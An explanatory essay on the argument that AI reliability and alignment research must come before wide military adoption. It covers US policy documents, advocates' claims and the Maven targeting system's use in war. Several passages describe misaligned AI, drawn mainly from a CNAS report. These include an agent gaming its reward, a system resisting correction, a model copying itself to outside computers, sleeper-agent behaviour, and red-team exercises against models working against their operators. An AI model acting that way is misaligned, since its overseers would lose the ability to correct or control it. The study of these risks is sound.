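# The national security argument that AI must be reliable before it can be adopted

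## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The adoption argument is that governments should fund AI safety and reliability because they cannot use AI widely without them. People usually make this argument to the officials who run armed forces and intelligence agencies, especially in the United States. Many people who call for AI safety ask these officials to give something up, usually speed or a lead over China. People who make the adoption argument instead say that the funding that makes AI less dangerous will also produce military AI that people will use. *Adoption* here means real, repeated use by a military or agency. Buying or authorising a system does not count, and neither does *fielding* it, which means giving it to operators whether or not they use it.

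An invented example shows the problem the argument starts from. An army division receives an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions between them. The agent plans resupply convoys. It takes in requests for fuel and ammunition, reports on roads and enemy activity, and a list of working trucks, then picks routes, departure times and escorts and drafts the movement orders. It does in a few minutes what takes the division's staff most of a night. During exercises it produced 200 plans, and staff officers judged four of them bad. One of the four would have sent fuel trucks over a bridge that engineers had already reported destroyed. Nobody could explain what set those four apart from the rest.

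The division's commander might well refuse to use the agent, even though its error rate of two per cent may be lower than her own staff's when they are tired. She is responsible if a convoy is destroyed. After a year with her staff, she knows who gets careless about bridges, and she can ask a captain why he chose the northern road. For the agent, she has only a score from exercises.

The Pentagon (the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) takes doubts like hers seriously. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives several reasons why comprehensive testing no longer works for many AI components. Their outputs are unpredictable in practice, small changes in input can alter them, some models are opaque, and behaviour depends in complicated ways on training data. Developers also keep changing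 the system while testers test it. Testers therefore struggle to generalise from any one test, and 200 exercise plans may reveal little about how a system would perform in the first week of a war in which an enemy jams the radios and plants false road reports.

Her refusal can take two forms. She can decline the agent outright, or she can accept it and have the staff replan every convoy by hand before a truck moves. A procurement office would count the second as a success.

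### The terms

Section 6 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines four of the words that advocates use. President Trump signed the memorandum, which sets AI policy for US defence and intelligence agencies, on 5 June 2026. *Reliability* is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". For the convoy agent, the given conditions are roughly those of the exercise, with known roads, working radios and honest reports. *Robustness* is the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including those "outside intended operating conditions". For the convoy agent, these include jamming and planted reports.

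*Steerability* is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". If the commander decides this week that her drivers' lives matter more than punctuality, someone has to be able to make the agent plan accordingly. *Controllability* is the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". For her, that means seeing a bad order in time to stop the trucks. Commanders like her are still the ones who make the corrections. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, reads the memorandum as holding commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI.

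The White House's definitions of reliability and robustness closely follow an international standard, which the US standards agency NIST quotes in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), but the small differences matter somewhat. The standard defines reliability "for a given time interval", and the White House left that phrase out. A supplier may replace the model underneath the convoy agent next month, and the 200 exercise plans would then describe a product that no longer exists. On robustness, the standard refers to a system keeping "its level of performance", while the White House wrote "a level", so an agent that gets worse under jamming but still functions could perhaps meet the White House definition. Testers at the Department of Defense use "robustness" more strictly, to mean a model's worst-case performance rather than its average or peak. Their usage is better suited to discussing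 rare and very large harms, which an average can hide.

All four words name properties of a system. *Assurance* is the evidence and procedures that justify confidence that a system will behave as required. The White House uses the word as a heading without defining it, and under that heading also demands that no supplier be able to switch off a system on which troops depend. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is closer to the ordinary meaning. Its *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) describes the task as providing "justified confidence" to people ranging from commanders to taxpayers and allies. In GovernmentCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support*, Jane Pinelis, who led the office's assurance work, spoke of supplying arguments and evidence that systems meet the warfighter's requirements.

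An AI system can be reliable without anyone having assurance that it is. The convoy agent might be excellent, but if its makers have no way to show it, the commander is right to leave it switched off. She lacks assurance when she refuses to use it, but she can't tell whether she also lacks a reliable agent. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, connects assurance to adoption by treating justified confidence and assurance as instrumental in winning over the end users of AI that the service has already fielded.

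Much of the evidence comes from *test and evaluation*, the formal trials and checks that a system undergoes before and during service. The term TEVV, common in US documents, adds verification (checking that the system meets its written specification) and validation (checking that it meets the needs of its intended use). Test and evaluation would include a trial of the convoy agent on a range with jammed radios and a review of its orders six months into a deployment.

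An AI system has *alignment* when its aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching. Steerability is the closest of the White House's four terms. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why misalignment differs from unreliability and gives a logistics algorithm as one example. An imperfect algorithm wastes some fuel, while a misaligned one consistently optimises for the wrong thing and can create a systematic weakness.

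Suppose the convoy agent's developers rewarded it for punctual arrivals, and it learned to send nearly all traffic down one fast highway. It scored very well in exercises because nobody mined the highway, but in a war the enemy would notice the pattern within days and could mine it. A more capable version would do more harm because it would be better at concentrating the traffic. CNAS describes both good test results and harm that grows with capability as marks of misalignment. It adds that a misaligned system may resist attempts to correct it.

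*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, major war or lasting loss of human control over AI. Engineers ordinarily use "safety" to cover much smaller harms as well. In the standard that NIST quotes, a system is unsafe if it leads to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment, so one overturned truck is enough. Losing a whole convoy would be a tragedy, but the convoy agent could contribute to a catastrophe only through a longer chain of events, for instance if it massed ammunition near a border and the government on the other side took this for the start of an attack. Loss of control could happen differently, through what CNAS describes as self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there, largely beyond its operators' power to change it or shut it down.

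### The five premises

With these terms the adoption argument comes to five premises.

1. Armed forces and agencies do not field AI that is unreliable, or they field it and their people do not use it.
2. Investment in reliability removes that obstacle.
3. The same investment lowers catastrophic risk.
4. The extra use and speed that follow do not cancel the gain.
5. Officials who accept the argument fund the work that premise 3 needs.

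An official who wants a stronger army needs only premises 1 and 2. If they hold, spending on reliability is worthwhile, even if he has no opinion about catastrophe. Premises 3, 4 and 5 matter to someone who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe. This division explains much of the argument's appeal, but it is also where the argument is most likely to go wrong, because the official can fund exactly what premises 1 and 2 recommend and stop there. For example, he might buy better road data and a larger set of exercises for the convoy agent, and the commander might start using it without anyone having learned anything about whether AI systems conceal their aims.

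Premise 2 implicitly assumes that unreliability is what prevents adoption. If the division's classified network cannot run the agent, the division cannot use it to plan convoys, even if the agent has passed every test.

Premise 4 is a claim about the product of two numbers, the chance *r* that one system causes a catastrophe in a year of service and the number *n* of such systems in service. When *r* is very small and the systems fail independently, the total chance of a catastrophe per year is about *r* × *n*. Suppose that investment halves *r* and that *n* triples because commanders now trust the systems. The total chance would then be one and a half times what it was, so the world would be more dangerous even though Premise 3 was true of each system. This calculation leaves out *acceleration*, meaning faster development or use of AI than would otherwise have happened, which could also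 raise the risk by giving rivals a reason to hurry.

### Gate and aid

Advocates often call reliability a "precondition" of adoption, which can mean two things. It can mean that safety is a *gate*, a condition that can keep a system out of use until its makers meet it. It can also mean that safety work is an *aid*, which gets systems into use sooner but cannot stop them from being used.

The two readings lead to different requests. An adviser who sees reliability as a gate to adoption asks the official to sign a rule that no convoy agent may issue movement orders until testers outside the programme have tried it against jamming and planted reports and approved it. An adviser who sees reliability as an aid to adoption asks for money, perhaps for a test range and research into why the agent picks particular roads, so that the division can have it in service by spring. If the agent fails a trial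 one week before deployment, the rule keeps it out of use, whereas with only the money, the commander receives a report on the failure and the deployment date stays the same.

A sensible official might want both the gate and the aid, since a gate without money for testing is mostly a delay. But an official in a hurry will find the aid much easier to grant, so an adviser who says "precondition" without defining it should expect to get the aid rather than the gate.

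US policy contains elements of each. The Department of Defense lists certifications that programmes need at various stages, including cybersecurity approval, airworthiness and a special review for autonomous weapons. These are gates, although some of them would not apply to a convoy agent that does not fly or fire weapons. The White House orders agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and in the same section orders them to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Read strictly, the order about assurance is also a gate, but a weak one, because a system designed to be reliable can still be unreliable and the section does not name an office that can refuse a system.

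Readers of the memorandum disagree about which element dominates. Nguyen and Horowitz view it more favourably than others do. Nguyen, a former official of the National Security Agency, sees speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off", and Horowitz finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC headlined its article *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

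### The modest claim and the strong claim

Advocates also differ over what safety work does for the user. The modest claim is that it provides the assurance that wide use requires. Safety work gives the commander grounds to trust the convoy agent, even though the agent plans no better than before.

The Trump administration adopted a version of this claim in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the official plan, says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. Its behaviour is therefore hard to predict, which can make advanced AI "challenging to use" in defence and wherever else lives are at stake. With research breakthroughs, the plan says, the United States "will be better able to use AI systems to their fullest potential". This wording presents the research as an aid to using AI, and falls well short of saying that the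 armed forces cannot use AI until the research succeeds. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan, although the plan does include interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and AI control. An adviser in Washington therefore has an obvious reason to say "reliability" instead of "safety".

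CNAS makes the modest claim as a forecast. It says the main limit on military AI so far has been that systems were not capable enough, and that trust will become the limit as they improve. On that view, premise 1 is more about the near future than the past.

The strong claim is that alignment research itself makes AI more capable. The technical version uses the term *alignment tax*, the extra burden of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* speculates that this tax could fall below zero, meaning that alignment work would make a system perform better. Rosenblatt (2025) made the case to policymakers in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, arguing that alignment research is probably key to a competitive edge. His company does such research and wants more government support for it.

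Rosenblatt's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less toxic and dangerous. He says the leading companies adopted it mainly because it made their products much better. He also cites ten recent papers, one of which reports that a model scores higher on mathematics problems when it receives feedback on each step of its reasoning.

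This shows that some techniques labeled as alignment improve performance, but it is weaker support for the claim as an official would understand it. None of the ten papers describes a military trial, and several concern methods that a developer with no interest in safety would try anyway. One is about reducing the alignment tax, which implies that the tax exists. Rosenblatt grants that not every technique will have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and that human feedback has serious shortcomings as an alignment method.

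The adoption argument does not need the strong claim. A system's value to a force can be treated as its performance multiplied by the share of the work that people let it do. If the convoy agent's original performance is set at 1 and the staff give it 5 per cent of convoys, its value is 0.05. If assurance makes it ten per cent worse, because it must now stop and check its sources, but the staff then give it 60 per cent of convoys, its value rises to 0.54. The commander is far better off even though the alignment tax is positive.

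The strong claim also creates problems for the rest of the argument. If a technique improves performance, companies have a reason to pay for it themselves, as they did with human feedback, so the case for public money covers only the research they neglect. Premise 4 also becomes harder to defend, because safety work would speed up the development of more powerful AI rather than the use of existing AI, as the modest claim has it. An advocate who tells an official that alignment research will help win the race concedes part of what a critic of the race wants to prove.

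## How the argument has been put to officials since 2020

### From testing to trust

The early versions of the adoption argument came from former senior officials and concerned testing rather than alignment. In October 2020 the consultancy WestExec Advisors released a report by Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Gabrielle Chefitz of WestExec. According to *Building Trust Through Testing*, a page on which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) introduced the report, they argued that better test and evaluation would increase trust in machine learning systems and so get them deployed sooner. A Pentagon official could accept this argument without worrying about AI more than about ordinary military equipment such as trucks.

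CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, an account of the launch event, lists what they wanted from the Pentagon: research with industry and academia, a body in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to coordinate testing, and a testing framework that varies with the risk. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, a reprint from the trade outlet FedScoop, reports that they also wanted Congress to give the Pentagon more flexible authority to buy testing tools and studies from private firms. It adds that some people expected Flournoy to run the Pentagon if Joe Biden won the election.

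The speakers at the launch were nervous about requiring systems to pass a test before adoption, though a framework that varies with the risk could easily require this of the riskiest ones. Jane Pinelis, who then ran testing at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described a fear inside the department that testing would become a "bottleneck". Flournoy shared it, because a Pentagon that tested too slowly could lose its technical advantage. Haines expected high standards and asked whether the department could meet them while promoting innovation rather than stifling it. They presented testing as an aid and treated its power to hold a system back as a drawback to be limited. The dangers they discussed were brittle models, poisoned data and the difficulty of fitting AI into larger systems.

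In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise it and the president, restated the same idea as a prediction. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* says that if AI routinely fails, or is unpredictable in ways that can do serious harm, leaders won't adopt it, operators won't use it, Congress won't fund it and the public won't support it. This is the broadest version of premise 1. It contains four predictions, and only the one about operators resembles the convoy commander's refusal. Operators find out quickly when a tool is bad, but Congress and the public mostly find out when a failure makes the news, so their refusal is a weak protection against a rare failure that hasn't happened yet.

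Most of the commission's requests were for measures to help make AI reliable. It asked for federal research money for security, robustness and interpretability, a new kind of test and evaluation with live and virtual ranges, better metrics from NIST, and a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every security department and armed service. It also asked for a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk systems. This came closer to a condition for adoption, although the commissioners' summary does not specify whether reviewers could reject a system.

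The commissioners left the main judgement, how much confidence is enough in the circumstances, to the people who use the system. A note adds a rule from an engineering standard that the more anyone depends on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence must be. For the convoy agent, this would mean more evidence before it issues movement orders than before it drafts them. The commissioners also wanted government to be able to catch critical flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters". Their concern here was accountability, including for misuse, and they did not single out loss of control over AI.

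By June 2022 the Pentagon was making the argument to its own staff. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) quotes the department's strategy, which names trust as the "desired end state" of its work on responsible AI. According to the strategy, without trust, warfighters and leaders "will not employ AI effectively" and the public will not support its continued use. This claim is weaker than the commission's prediction that operators would not use the systems at all, and probably easier to defend, because "effectively" also covers the division staff who accept the convoy agent and then replan every convoy by hand. Pinelis, by then the Pentagon's chief of AI assurance, was to give the effort executive guidance, so an official who had worried about the bottleneck was now helping to decide how much testing there would be.

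### Flournoy's warning about one bad failure

Flournoy put the case to the Senate in 2023, when some researchers were calling for a pause in AI development. Her statement was a *Foreign Affairs* article, *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy, 2023), in which she argued that a pause was impossible and would be a mistake while China was trying to overtake the United States. She wanted the Pentagon to "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI and, as part of the same programme, to spend more on AI safety and security research.

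Flournoy's reason for the spending differs from the commission's. She predicted that the first time an AI application led to a very bad decision on the battlefield, warfighters would stop trusting it and politicians would probably suspend or prohibit its use. In the convoy case, one plan that sends fuel trucks into a minefield could get every planning agent in the army switched off, including good ones built by other teams. This supports a central safety budget more strongly than Flournoy argues. If one programme's carelessness can shut down all the others, no single programme has enough reason to pay to prevent it, so someone above them has to fund that work.

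But on this account, the unreliable system does get into service, and people stop using it only after it has done the damage. If that is what usually happens, unreliability does not keep AI out of use early enough to prevent it.

Safety research is one item on Flournoy's long list of proposals. She also asked for shared data and computing, a corps of technologists, a career track for people who buy software, flexible budgets, bridge funding for promising pilots and easier visas for foreign scientists. Most of these address slow purchasing and a lack of skilled staff. A few of her proposals set conditions on suppliers, so they work somewhat like requirements for adoption. Suppliers would have to disclose where their training data came from, and the Pentagon should make sure that users and developers can explain the behaviour of any model it adopts, though "without stifling innovation". She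 also suggested that the Pentagon consider holding suppliers to data protection and cybersecurity standards.

Flournoy then adds that such guardrails could make AI safer "not just for the armed forces, but for everyone". This is premise 3, and she offers no further support for it. Good cybersecurity at a supplier might well stop a hostile state from stealing a dangerous model, which would benefit everyone, but it would not show whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended.

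She mentions catastrophic risks, noting that the heads of almost every major US AI laboratory had signed a letter describing AI as a possible existential threat and that biologists worry about AI-designed pathogens. But her requests mainly address the other dangers she raises, which are misidentified targets, opaque models that mislead military planners, and enemies who corrupt data. She also discloses that she had advised Shield AI and was advising Rhombus Power, two companies whose AI products the US military uses, so she had a commercial interest in adoption.

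### The AI Action Plan and the groups that welcomed it

The politics became less friendly to AI safety in 2025. Steptoe recalls that Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House nevertheless included the modest version of the adoption argument from the previous section in its AI Action Plan that July. In this version, poorly understood models are unpredictable and therefore hard to use in defence.

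The plan, in the copy that AGORA keeps, makes three requests on this basis. The first is for a technology programme in interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The second is for the government's next research strategy to prioritise the same subjects. The third is for a "hackathon" in which academics try to find weaknesses in AI systems. Breaking Defense, which covered the plan for a military readership, added that unpredictability arguably makes generative AI hard to trust even when the stakes are lower, and pointed to a warning in a recent Marine Corps field manual.

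All three requests offer help, but none would give anyone the power to withdraw a deployed model, even if DARPA's programme found that nobody could explain why the model chose its targets. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration blames slow adoption in large organisations, such as those in healthcare, on distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. It wants a "try-first" culture in response. The plan therefore contains two remedies for distrust, learning how the systems work and having people use them to see what happens. The second is much cheaper and shows results sooner. The administration also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing American adoption of AI with that of rivals, but those comparisons don't measure how well the AI works.

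Several policy groups had asked for something like the research programme, or were pleased to see it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the Federation pressed for interpretability research when the administration invited public comments in February 2025. It calls the result "a promising step". The Federation had also asked the government to favour interpretable AI when buying for high-stakes uses, but did not get this. Such a preference would not bar the government from buying a model nobody can explain, but the supplier could lose a sale over it. The Federation also makes the adoption argument, warning that AI which is not always reliable and secure could be used less, which would weaken American leadership. It adds that the plan will remain an aspiration without money, staff and deadlines.

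Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the programme and wanted it to address security and reliability problems that industry neglects, such as how multiple AI agents behave when they interact. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called the opacity of current models "a serious national security risk". LawAI, a legal research group, approved of the link between interpretability and defence use and thought each of the three actions would probably help make frontier AI secure.

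IAPS and LawAI both work on the dangers of advanced AI. The plan addresses catastrophic risk in a section on testing the most powerful models for new national security risks, including help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. LawAI gave that section as its first reason for praising the plan. The passage on interpretability is concerned instead with the difficulty of using AI where lives are at stake. The groups largely kept these topics separate, as the plan does. O'Brien wrote of security and reliability, and the Federation discussed interpretability in terms of technical progress and public trust, with biosecurity under a separate heading.

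This is not dishonest, since a group can believe both that interpretability research reduces the chance of catastrophe and that it helps commanders. It is also sensible to praise an administration in terms it will accept. But the agencies that choose projects are left with only one written reason, that AI is hard to use, and an official can act on that reason without going beyond premises 1 and 2.

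### Rosenblatt and Berg's promise of stronger AI

All these speakers promise officials AI that they can use, but in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) promise AI that is more powerful. Their article, published in The Wall Street Journal on 1 December 2025, is the most public statement of the strong claim. Rosenblatt heads AE Studio, the company behind the earlier essay on a negative alignment tax, and Berg is a research director there. They write that "alignment research accelerates AI capabilities", that Beijing has grasped this and many American policymakers have not, and that whoever solves the technical problems will build more capable systems and win the race.

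The evidence about China does not support that claim. The paper cites an $8.2 billion fund for the AI industry, a Chinese policy since 2017 of building AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and military strategists who want systems to stay under command. These show that Chinese leaders want a strong AI industry and control over what it produces. A government can want controllable AI without believing that control makes AI more capable.

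They support the claim about capability itself with an analogy and two brief remarks about practice. The F-16, they argue, became the most successful fighter in history because of its strict design constraints. They add that giving models structured frameworks for thinking improves them dramatically, and that most major laboratories have adopted techniques meant to make AI more aligned. In the newspaper, they present the negative alignment tax as a fact, although AE Studio's essay had put it forward as speculation.

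They ask the government to fund neglected alignment research directly, as it once did with cryptography. They also want large Pentagon contracts for AI to require suppliers to spend computing resources on interpretability, shutdown procedures that cannot be bypassed, removing hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour and keeping a system's objectives stable over time. Finally, they want the government to build special research zones on federal land, with alignment requirements from the start.

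The contract clause looks the most like a gate, and Rosenblatt and Berg expect it to ensure that deployed systems meet "defense-grade security standards". As they describe it, the clause requires a supplier to do research but not to achieve any particular result. A company could spend the required computing time searching for sleeper agents, find no way of detecting them, and deliver the model on schedule, and it would still have met its obligation. To be a gate, the contract would also need a test that the model has to pass and someone entitled to reject the model if it fails.

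The authors also say private companies neglect these problems because the problems "lack commercial importance", which is hard to reconcile with the promise of more capable systems. Perhaps they mean that some features, such as a shutdown procedure that an enemy cannot defeat, matter to an army but hardly at all to a business. That is plausible, but then the research mostly gives the military grounds for trusting a system in combat, which is the modest claim again.

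The article alludes to catastrophe by opening with Herman Kahn, the strategist who made Americans think about nuclear war and the collapse of civilisation, and saying that AI has brought the country to a similar point. It also predicts models that design their own successors. But the consequence it draws is that the United States would be stuck in a "reactive posture", patching holes after adversaries exploit them, as it already is in cybersecurity. A reader who worried about losing control of AI would recognise the concern, but one who had never heard of it could finish the article thinking that the subject was Chinese hackers.

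### The argument under pressure for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon in effect replied to this argument. Its AI Acceleration Strategy, as CNAS quotes it, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes this can agree that AI is unreliable and still see no reason to delay adopting it.

In a paper published in March, CNAS called the urgency appropriate but argued that officials in a hurry would run into the problem anyway. Agencies now limit what AI systems can read and do. For example, an analysis system has restricted access to data, and a planning system cannot execute its own plans. Lifting these limits becomes more valuable as models improve, but CNAS expects doubts about alignment to hold agencies back. In that case, adoption would fail even though the division used the convoy agent every day, because it would never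 let the agent send an order to a truck.

Many of CNAS's requests are again aids. It cites the Action Plan's language on interpretability, control and robustness to support more federal alignment research, some of which it expects competing companies to leave undone. Other requests go further than those of earlier speakers. CNAS asks agencies to run exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, to test whether the safeguards would catch it. It also asks them to consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one misaligned model is not a single point of failure. The red-team exercises could supply the evidence for a gate, although CNAS does not ask for an office with the power to refuse a system.

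CNAS also describes very large harms more plainly than the other speakers do. It warns that a model could copy itself to outside computers, and that a misaligned model could help build its successors and pass its flaw on to them indefinitely. It says both failures may be impossible to reverse. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that pays for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI, supported the paper. Even so, CNAS appeals to defence officials by arguing that the "decisive edge" will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on.

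In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry criticized the Pentagon's policy of rapid AI adoption in War on the Rocks, a site for military and policy readers. They approve of much of the policy, including the removal of old barriers to adoption. But the January strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and it created a board that can waive testing rules not set in law. Kane and Chaudhry argue that these measures defeat the strategy's purpose, because military advantage depends more on how broadly a force uses AI than on who fields the newest model first. They say thirty days is too short to find out how a model fails, and that operators learn to distrust and work around a model fielded before its failures are understood.

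In the same article, Kane and Chaudhry give a reason to doubt the last step. They warn that language models write so fluently, with exact coordinates and ranked lists of targets, that operators may defer to them too much. Operators who defer to a system don't work around it. They could also do one and then the other, trusting the model until it fails badly and avoiding it afterwards. That would fit Flournoy's pattern, in which people refuse to use a system after an accident.

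Kane and Chaudhry mainly want money from Congress. The White House's June memorandum had already ordered standard testing methods, a plan for computing power and a reserve corps of outside experts, but had not directed funds to them. With proper funding, Kane and Chaudhry write, these measures "would speed adoption". They therefore treat testing as an aid to adoption, even though they begin by asking whether the Pentagon can evaluate AI before deploying it. Similarly, they treat the slowness of an existing security check as a problem. Officials must certify that a system is secure before it may run on a government network, and Kane and Chaudhry list slow certification as one of five shortfalls. The others are shortages of staff, computing power, usable data and evaluation, and only the last is directly about whether the AI works.

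They warn of invented facts, operators who trust AI too much and systems that nobody has properly tested, all of which are dangers of ordinary military use. They also state premise 1 plainly, writing that a commander "only fields what has passed a test they trust". Yet their article opens with Central Command using Claude, through the Maven targeting platform, to generate and rank targets at the start of a major campaign, and they say nobody outside the programme knows how accurate Maven now is.

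## Whether unreliability keeps AI out of military use

Maven is hard to reconcile with premise 1, the claim that unreliable AI is either not fielded or not used. The project began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes it as now a system for choosing targets and managing a battle, with Palantir as its main contractor. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports more than 20,000 US military users by mid-2025, and The Wire China reports that all US military commands now have it.

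The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign Washington called Operation Epic Fury. Central Command used Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry, in War on the Rocks, put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Humans still fired the weapons, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*.

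In published figures, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its score fell to 30 per cent in snow. The news platform Nordot credits these figures to Bloomberg, and OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) carried the opening of the Bloomberg article on 29 February 2024, two years before the first strikes on Iran. The figures come from work with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and measure how well soldiers and the program recognise things like tanks in images. They don't measure how often a strike hits the wrong place, and they don't cover Claude, which was added to Maven later.

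A commander can sensibly use a program that is worse than her analysts at recognising tanks. Suppose the analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the incoming images. At 84 per cent accuracy, they find about 8 per cent of the tanks. A program that scans every image at 60 per cent accuracy finds 60 per cent of them, and the analysts can spend their time checking what it found. This example ignores false alarms, which could take up all of the analysts' time, but it suggests why a force short of analysts would not wait for the program to match their accuracy.

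Kane and Chaudhry describe the 2024 figures as the most recent public test data, and Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The Pentagon may be keeping better results secret, so Epic Fury does not prove that the Pentagon used a system it knew to be unreliable.

Maven's early history is clearer. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East after six months, and it was about 80 per cent accurate a week into combat trials. By October 2019 Maven was helping to select targets. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died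 and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. A companion analysis of early AI targeting in Somalia, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), found that harm to civilians rose after AI was introduced, and no evidence that AI had reduced it. Such a rise can have many causes, but the military evidently put AI into combat without first publishing evidence that it made strikes more accurate.

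A disaster early in the war with Iran did not stop the campaign either. NDTV reported that the strikes had killed children at a girls' school in Minab within six days. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported the doubts that followed, but the campaign went on for another month. In May, GZERO Media (2026) still described Maven as central to US military operations. Flournoy had predicted that one very bad decision in battle would turn people against an AI application. Minab is a test of her prediction only if Maven helped choose the school, but the military kept using Maven despite the suspicion that it had.

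Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim about fielding. Unreliability could still limit use in four ways: the system may be unable to do the task, law or policy may forbid its use, certification may take too long, or operators may distrust it.

### Tasks that the system cannot do

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute think tank, argues that general-purpose machine learning is not good enough for safety-critical work, in which a failure during operation would harm people or the environment. Carchidi's standard is a performance guarantee, which means a system must be accurate enough, and consistent enough in giving the same output for the same input, to run without regular human supervision.

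His clearest evidence comes from Blocksworld, a test in which a program plans how to stack blocks. In 2024 researchers at Arizona State University compared o1-preview, then a new OpenAI model, with Fast Downward, an older planning program that follows explicit rules. The model solved 97.8 per cent of the standard problems but only 37.3 per cent of an altered and randomised set. On standard problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.63 per cent, while Fast Downward solved every problem in all the sets. If the convoy agent is like o1-preview, a division that tests it on ten-truck convoys will learn little about how it plans for sixty trucks.

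Carchidi also cites a 2025 study that varied the single character separating the examples in a prompt, such as a comma or an exclamation mark. The choice of character made a 45.6 per cent difference to the accuracy of another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on a common benchmark.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably do much better on these tests. Carchidi's argument depends more on the general pattern that scores improve without any guarantee of reliability. He quotes a 2025 National Academies report that describes the gap between 95 and 99.99999999 per cent as "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

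Carchidi concedes that unreliability "has not deterred usage", though he adds that people have mostly used language models where less is at stake. But when his report came out in March 2026, Central Command was using a language model to rank targets, and few uses could be more safety-critical by his own definition. People were still approving the strikes, so the war does not refute his claim about systems that run unsupervised, but it does show how an armed force gets around unreliability. Since about 2023, Carchidi writes, organisations have done most of the adapting, by rearranging their work around limitations they poorly understand. The convoy commander does the same when she has her staff replan every route.

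Maven's image-recognition models had similar trouble in unfamiliar places. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. According to UAS Vision, the early Maven team thought it important to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a deployment, because a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals missing from the training videos.

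The military discovered many of these failures because it had already taken the models into the field. Correcting them took time and data, perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images for one algorithm. The failures limited where Maven was worth using, but the military did not withdraw it.

### Rules that forbid its use

US policy restricts autonomous weapons more than software that advises commanders. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, notes that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks options for commanders. Maven does all of these, and the convoy agent would also fall outside the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon last updated the directive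 in 2023 and that President Trump has ordered another update. Under the present text, a drone that picks its own targets needs a special review however reliable it is, but a program that recommends targets to a human does not need one even if it is unreliable.

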